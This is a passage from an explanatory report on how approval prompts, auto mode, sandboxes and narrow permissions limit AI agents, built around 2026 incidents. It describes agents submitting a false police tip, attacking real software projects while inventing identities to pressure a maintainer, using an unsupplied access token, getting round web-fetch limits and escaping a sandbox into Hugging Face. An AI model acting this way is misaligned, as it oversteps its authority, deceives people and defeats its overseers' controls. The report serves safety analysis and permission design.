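Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 89.6%. People protecting their own files might do better than paid testers whose files weren't at risk. But the testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may be due to people who click quickly, since they reach 50 prompts sooner.

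Frequent prompts probably make approval a weaker safeguard because the right answer is nearly always yes. Reading each command carefully takes time and seldom changes the outcome, so users stop doing it.

Approval prompts are meant to limit the agent to one approved action at a time, but they have also led many users to create broad standing permissions to avoid being asked. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow, for example, any Python program. The second kind is almost as broad, because a Python program can do nearly anything its user can. About 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

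Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Many of those plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted, so the gap doesn't directly measure vigilance. Still, it suggests that a company would get a more considered answer by asking an employee to approve one grant for the whole task than by asking about every step.

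A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, avoids many of these questions because software enforces the limit. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious. Somebody has to configure each new tool, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

Auto mode takes less work to set up, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for individual and Team plans. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their work could explain part of the gap.

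In most of the misses Anthropic examined from an earlier test, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Noyan's permission classifier had a similar problem.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted the form, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the website gave no description.

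The agent could open live websites and send them information. Its practice tasks required only reading pages and filling in forms without submitting them, or working on saved copies. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited submitting forms in general.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, more than two months later, and told the police in October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others.

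A grant that allowed the agent to load pages but not submit forms would have prevented the false tip. Removing the ability to submit forms altogether would not have been practical, because an office agent needs to fill in forms. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, Anthropic thinks that stating the target, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. But Anthropic also notes that people give agents vague tasks every day.

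### Open internet access in a hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it had the developers' cyber filters switched off.

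Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

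The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and within an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines. Cutting off access didn't remove what the agents had already posted, so AISI worked with GitHub to clean it up. One agent had also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used.

The task required access to the simulated network and a way to download tools. A grant that let the agents read from approved sites but not post to them would have blocked the code submission and the messages to real people. A list of approved sites alone might not have been enough, because GitHub hosts both useful tools and the project the agent attacked. A model without hacking skills would have been less dangerous, but AISI was trying to measure those skills, and part of the attack was ordinary persuasive writing.

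AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. The permission hadn't changed, but newer models could do more with it, so their authority had grown. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI now wants evaluators to justify internet access instead of providing it by default. Requiring a justification is closer to a per-task grant than Anthropic's suspension, which also affects evaluations that need the live web.

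### Evaluations connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The models needed access only to a simulation and were told they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

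Fortune (2026) reported that in one case, Claude published software that 15 real systems installed, and it obtained and used a security company's credentials. In another case, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system wasn't part of the exercise.

One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not identify it until August 2026, too late to end the agent's access. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access while a test is running. When the classifier detects such access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

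These agents already had a suitable task-limited grant on paper, but nothing enforced it, so narrowing its wording would have made no difference. Models without hacking skills probably couldn't have broken into the systems, but they would also have been useless for the evaluation.

### An access token found during ordinary work

Another case in Anthropic's October report came from ordinary work. Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it found an access token in a public dashboard run by a state agency. With that token, it searched the agency's database without paying the required fee.

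The agent needed only data that the researcher was entitled to use. Its general web access let it reach a paid database once it found the token. Anthropic notified the agency, which could revoke the token if the agency had issued it. Anthropic has also built tools that, in its tests, blocked this and the other cases in the report.

A grant that listed only approved websites might have failed here, because the agency's site could reasonably have been on the list. The grant would also have needed to forbid using any credential the operator hadn't supplied. Auto mode has a similar rule, which blocks an agent that searches for other credentials after an access error. Removing an ability wouldn't have helped much, since an agent that can write ordinary data analysis code can also use a token.

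Commercial services can have the same weakness. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes how Aikido, a security firm, recreated an incident in which a customer's agent booked a gym class. The agent got past the simulated gym's limit on early booking in nine of ten runs. In two runs it also cancelled another fictional customer's reservation, because the gym's system didn't check whether it was allowed to. A grant limited to making one booking would have prevented the cancellations, but it would still have allowed the early bookings unless it also specified the permitted times.

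### Which incidents become public

These cases can't show how often agents misuse their permissions. Anthropic and AISI keep and search transcripts, but many companies may not. None of the organisations affected by the first three misconfigured evaluations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic notified them. Claude appears so often in these cases partly because Anthropic publishes its own incidents, so a developer with fewer reported incidents doesn't necessarily have safer agents.

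Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set that included the January incident. It later searched about 481 million, reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Dividing the four incidents by 481 million transcripts does not give a useful rate, because most of those transcripts were never flagged for signs of internet access. AISI's nine runs out of 43 is a proper rate, but it applies to a model with its filters off working on a very hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude the task had no solution within the rules.

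Successful restrictions rarely make the news, but Anthropic has published a few near misses. In one, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked the action.

### Why narrow permissions worked better in the laboratory

In Hagverdiyev's paired replay experiment, services with narrow permissions carried out none of the requests outside the task. The incidents show how much that result depended on the experiment's setup, though they don't contradict it.

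The experiment used working credentials, whereas in the four misconfigured evaluations the intended boundary didn't exist. Anthropic later searched its recent internal evaluations and found other misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, though none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a similar configuration flaw in tests of a Moonshot model. A company that relies on narrow permissions therefore has to test whether its systems block what the permissions exclude.

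Hagverdiyev also knew exactly which actions each task required, whereas real requests can be ambiguous. Anthropic's internal log describes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared branches (parallel versions of a project's code). In an example adapted from the log, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Software that wrote a grant from that request could easily have included permission to delete the shared branches, in which case the grant would not have prevented the deletion.

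Finally, the agents in the experiment had to send their requests to a service that checked each request, but capable agents sometimes find ways around such controls. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

The most extreme example involved OpenAI models in a hacking evaluation. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter that summarises the victim's account, the agent used a previously unknown flaw in a software cache to leave its sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion lasted four and a half days and involved about 17,600 actions. Narrower permissions wouldn't have helped if they still included access to the faulty cache. A model that couldn't find and exploit new flaws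 would probably have stayed inside the sandbox, so this incident supports leaving an ability out of a model more strongly than the others do.
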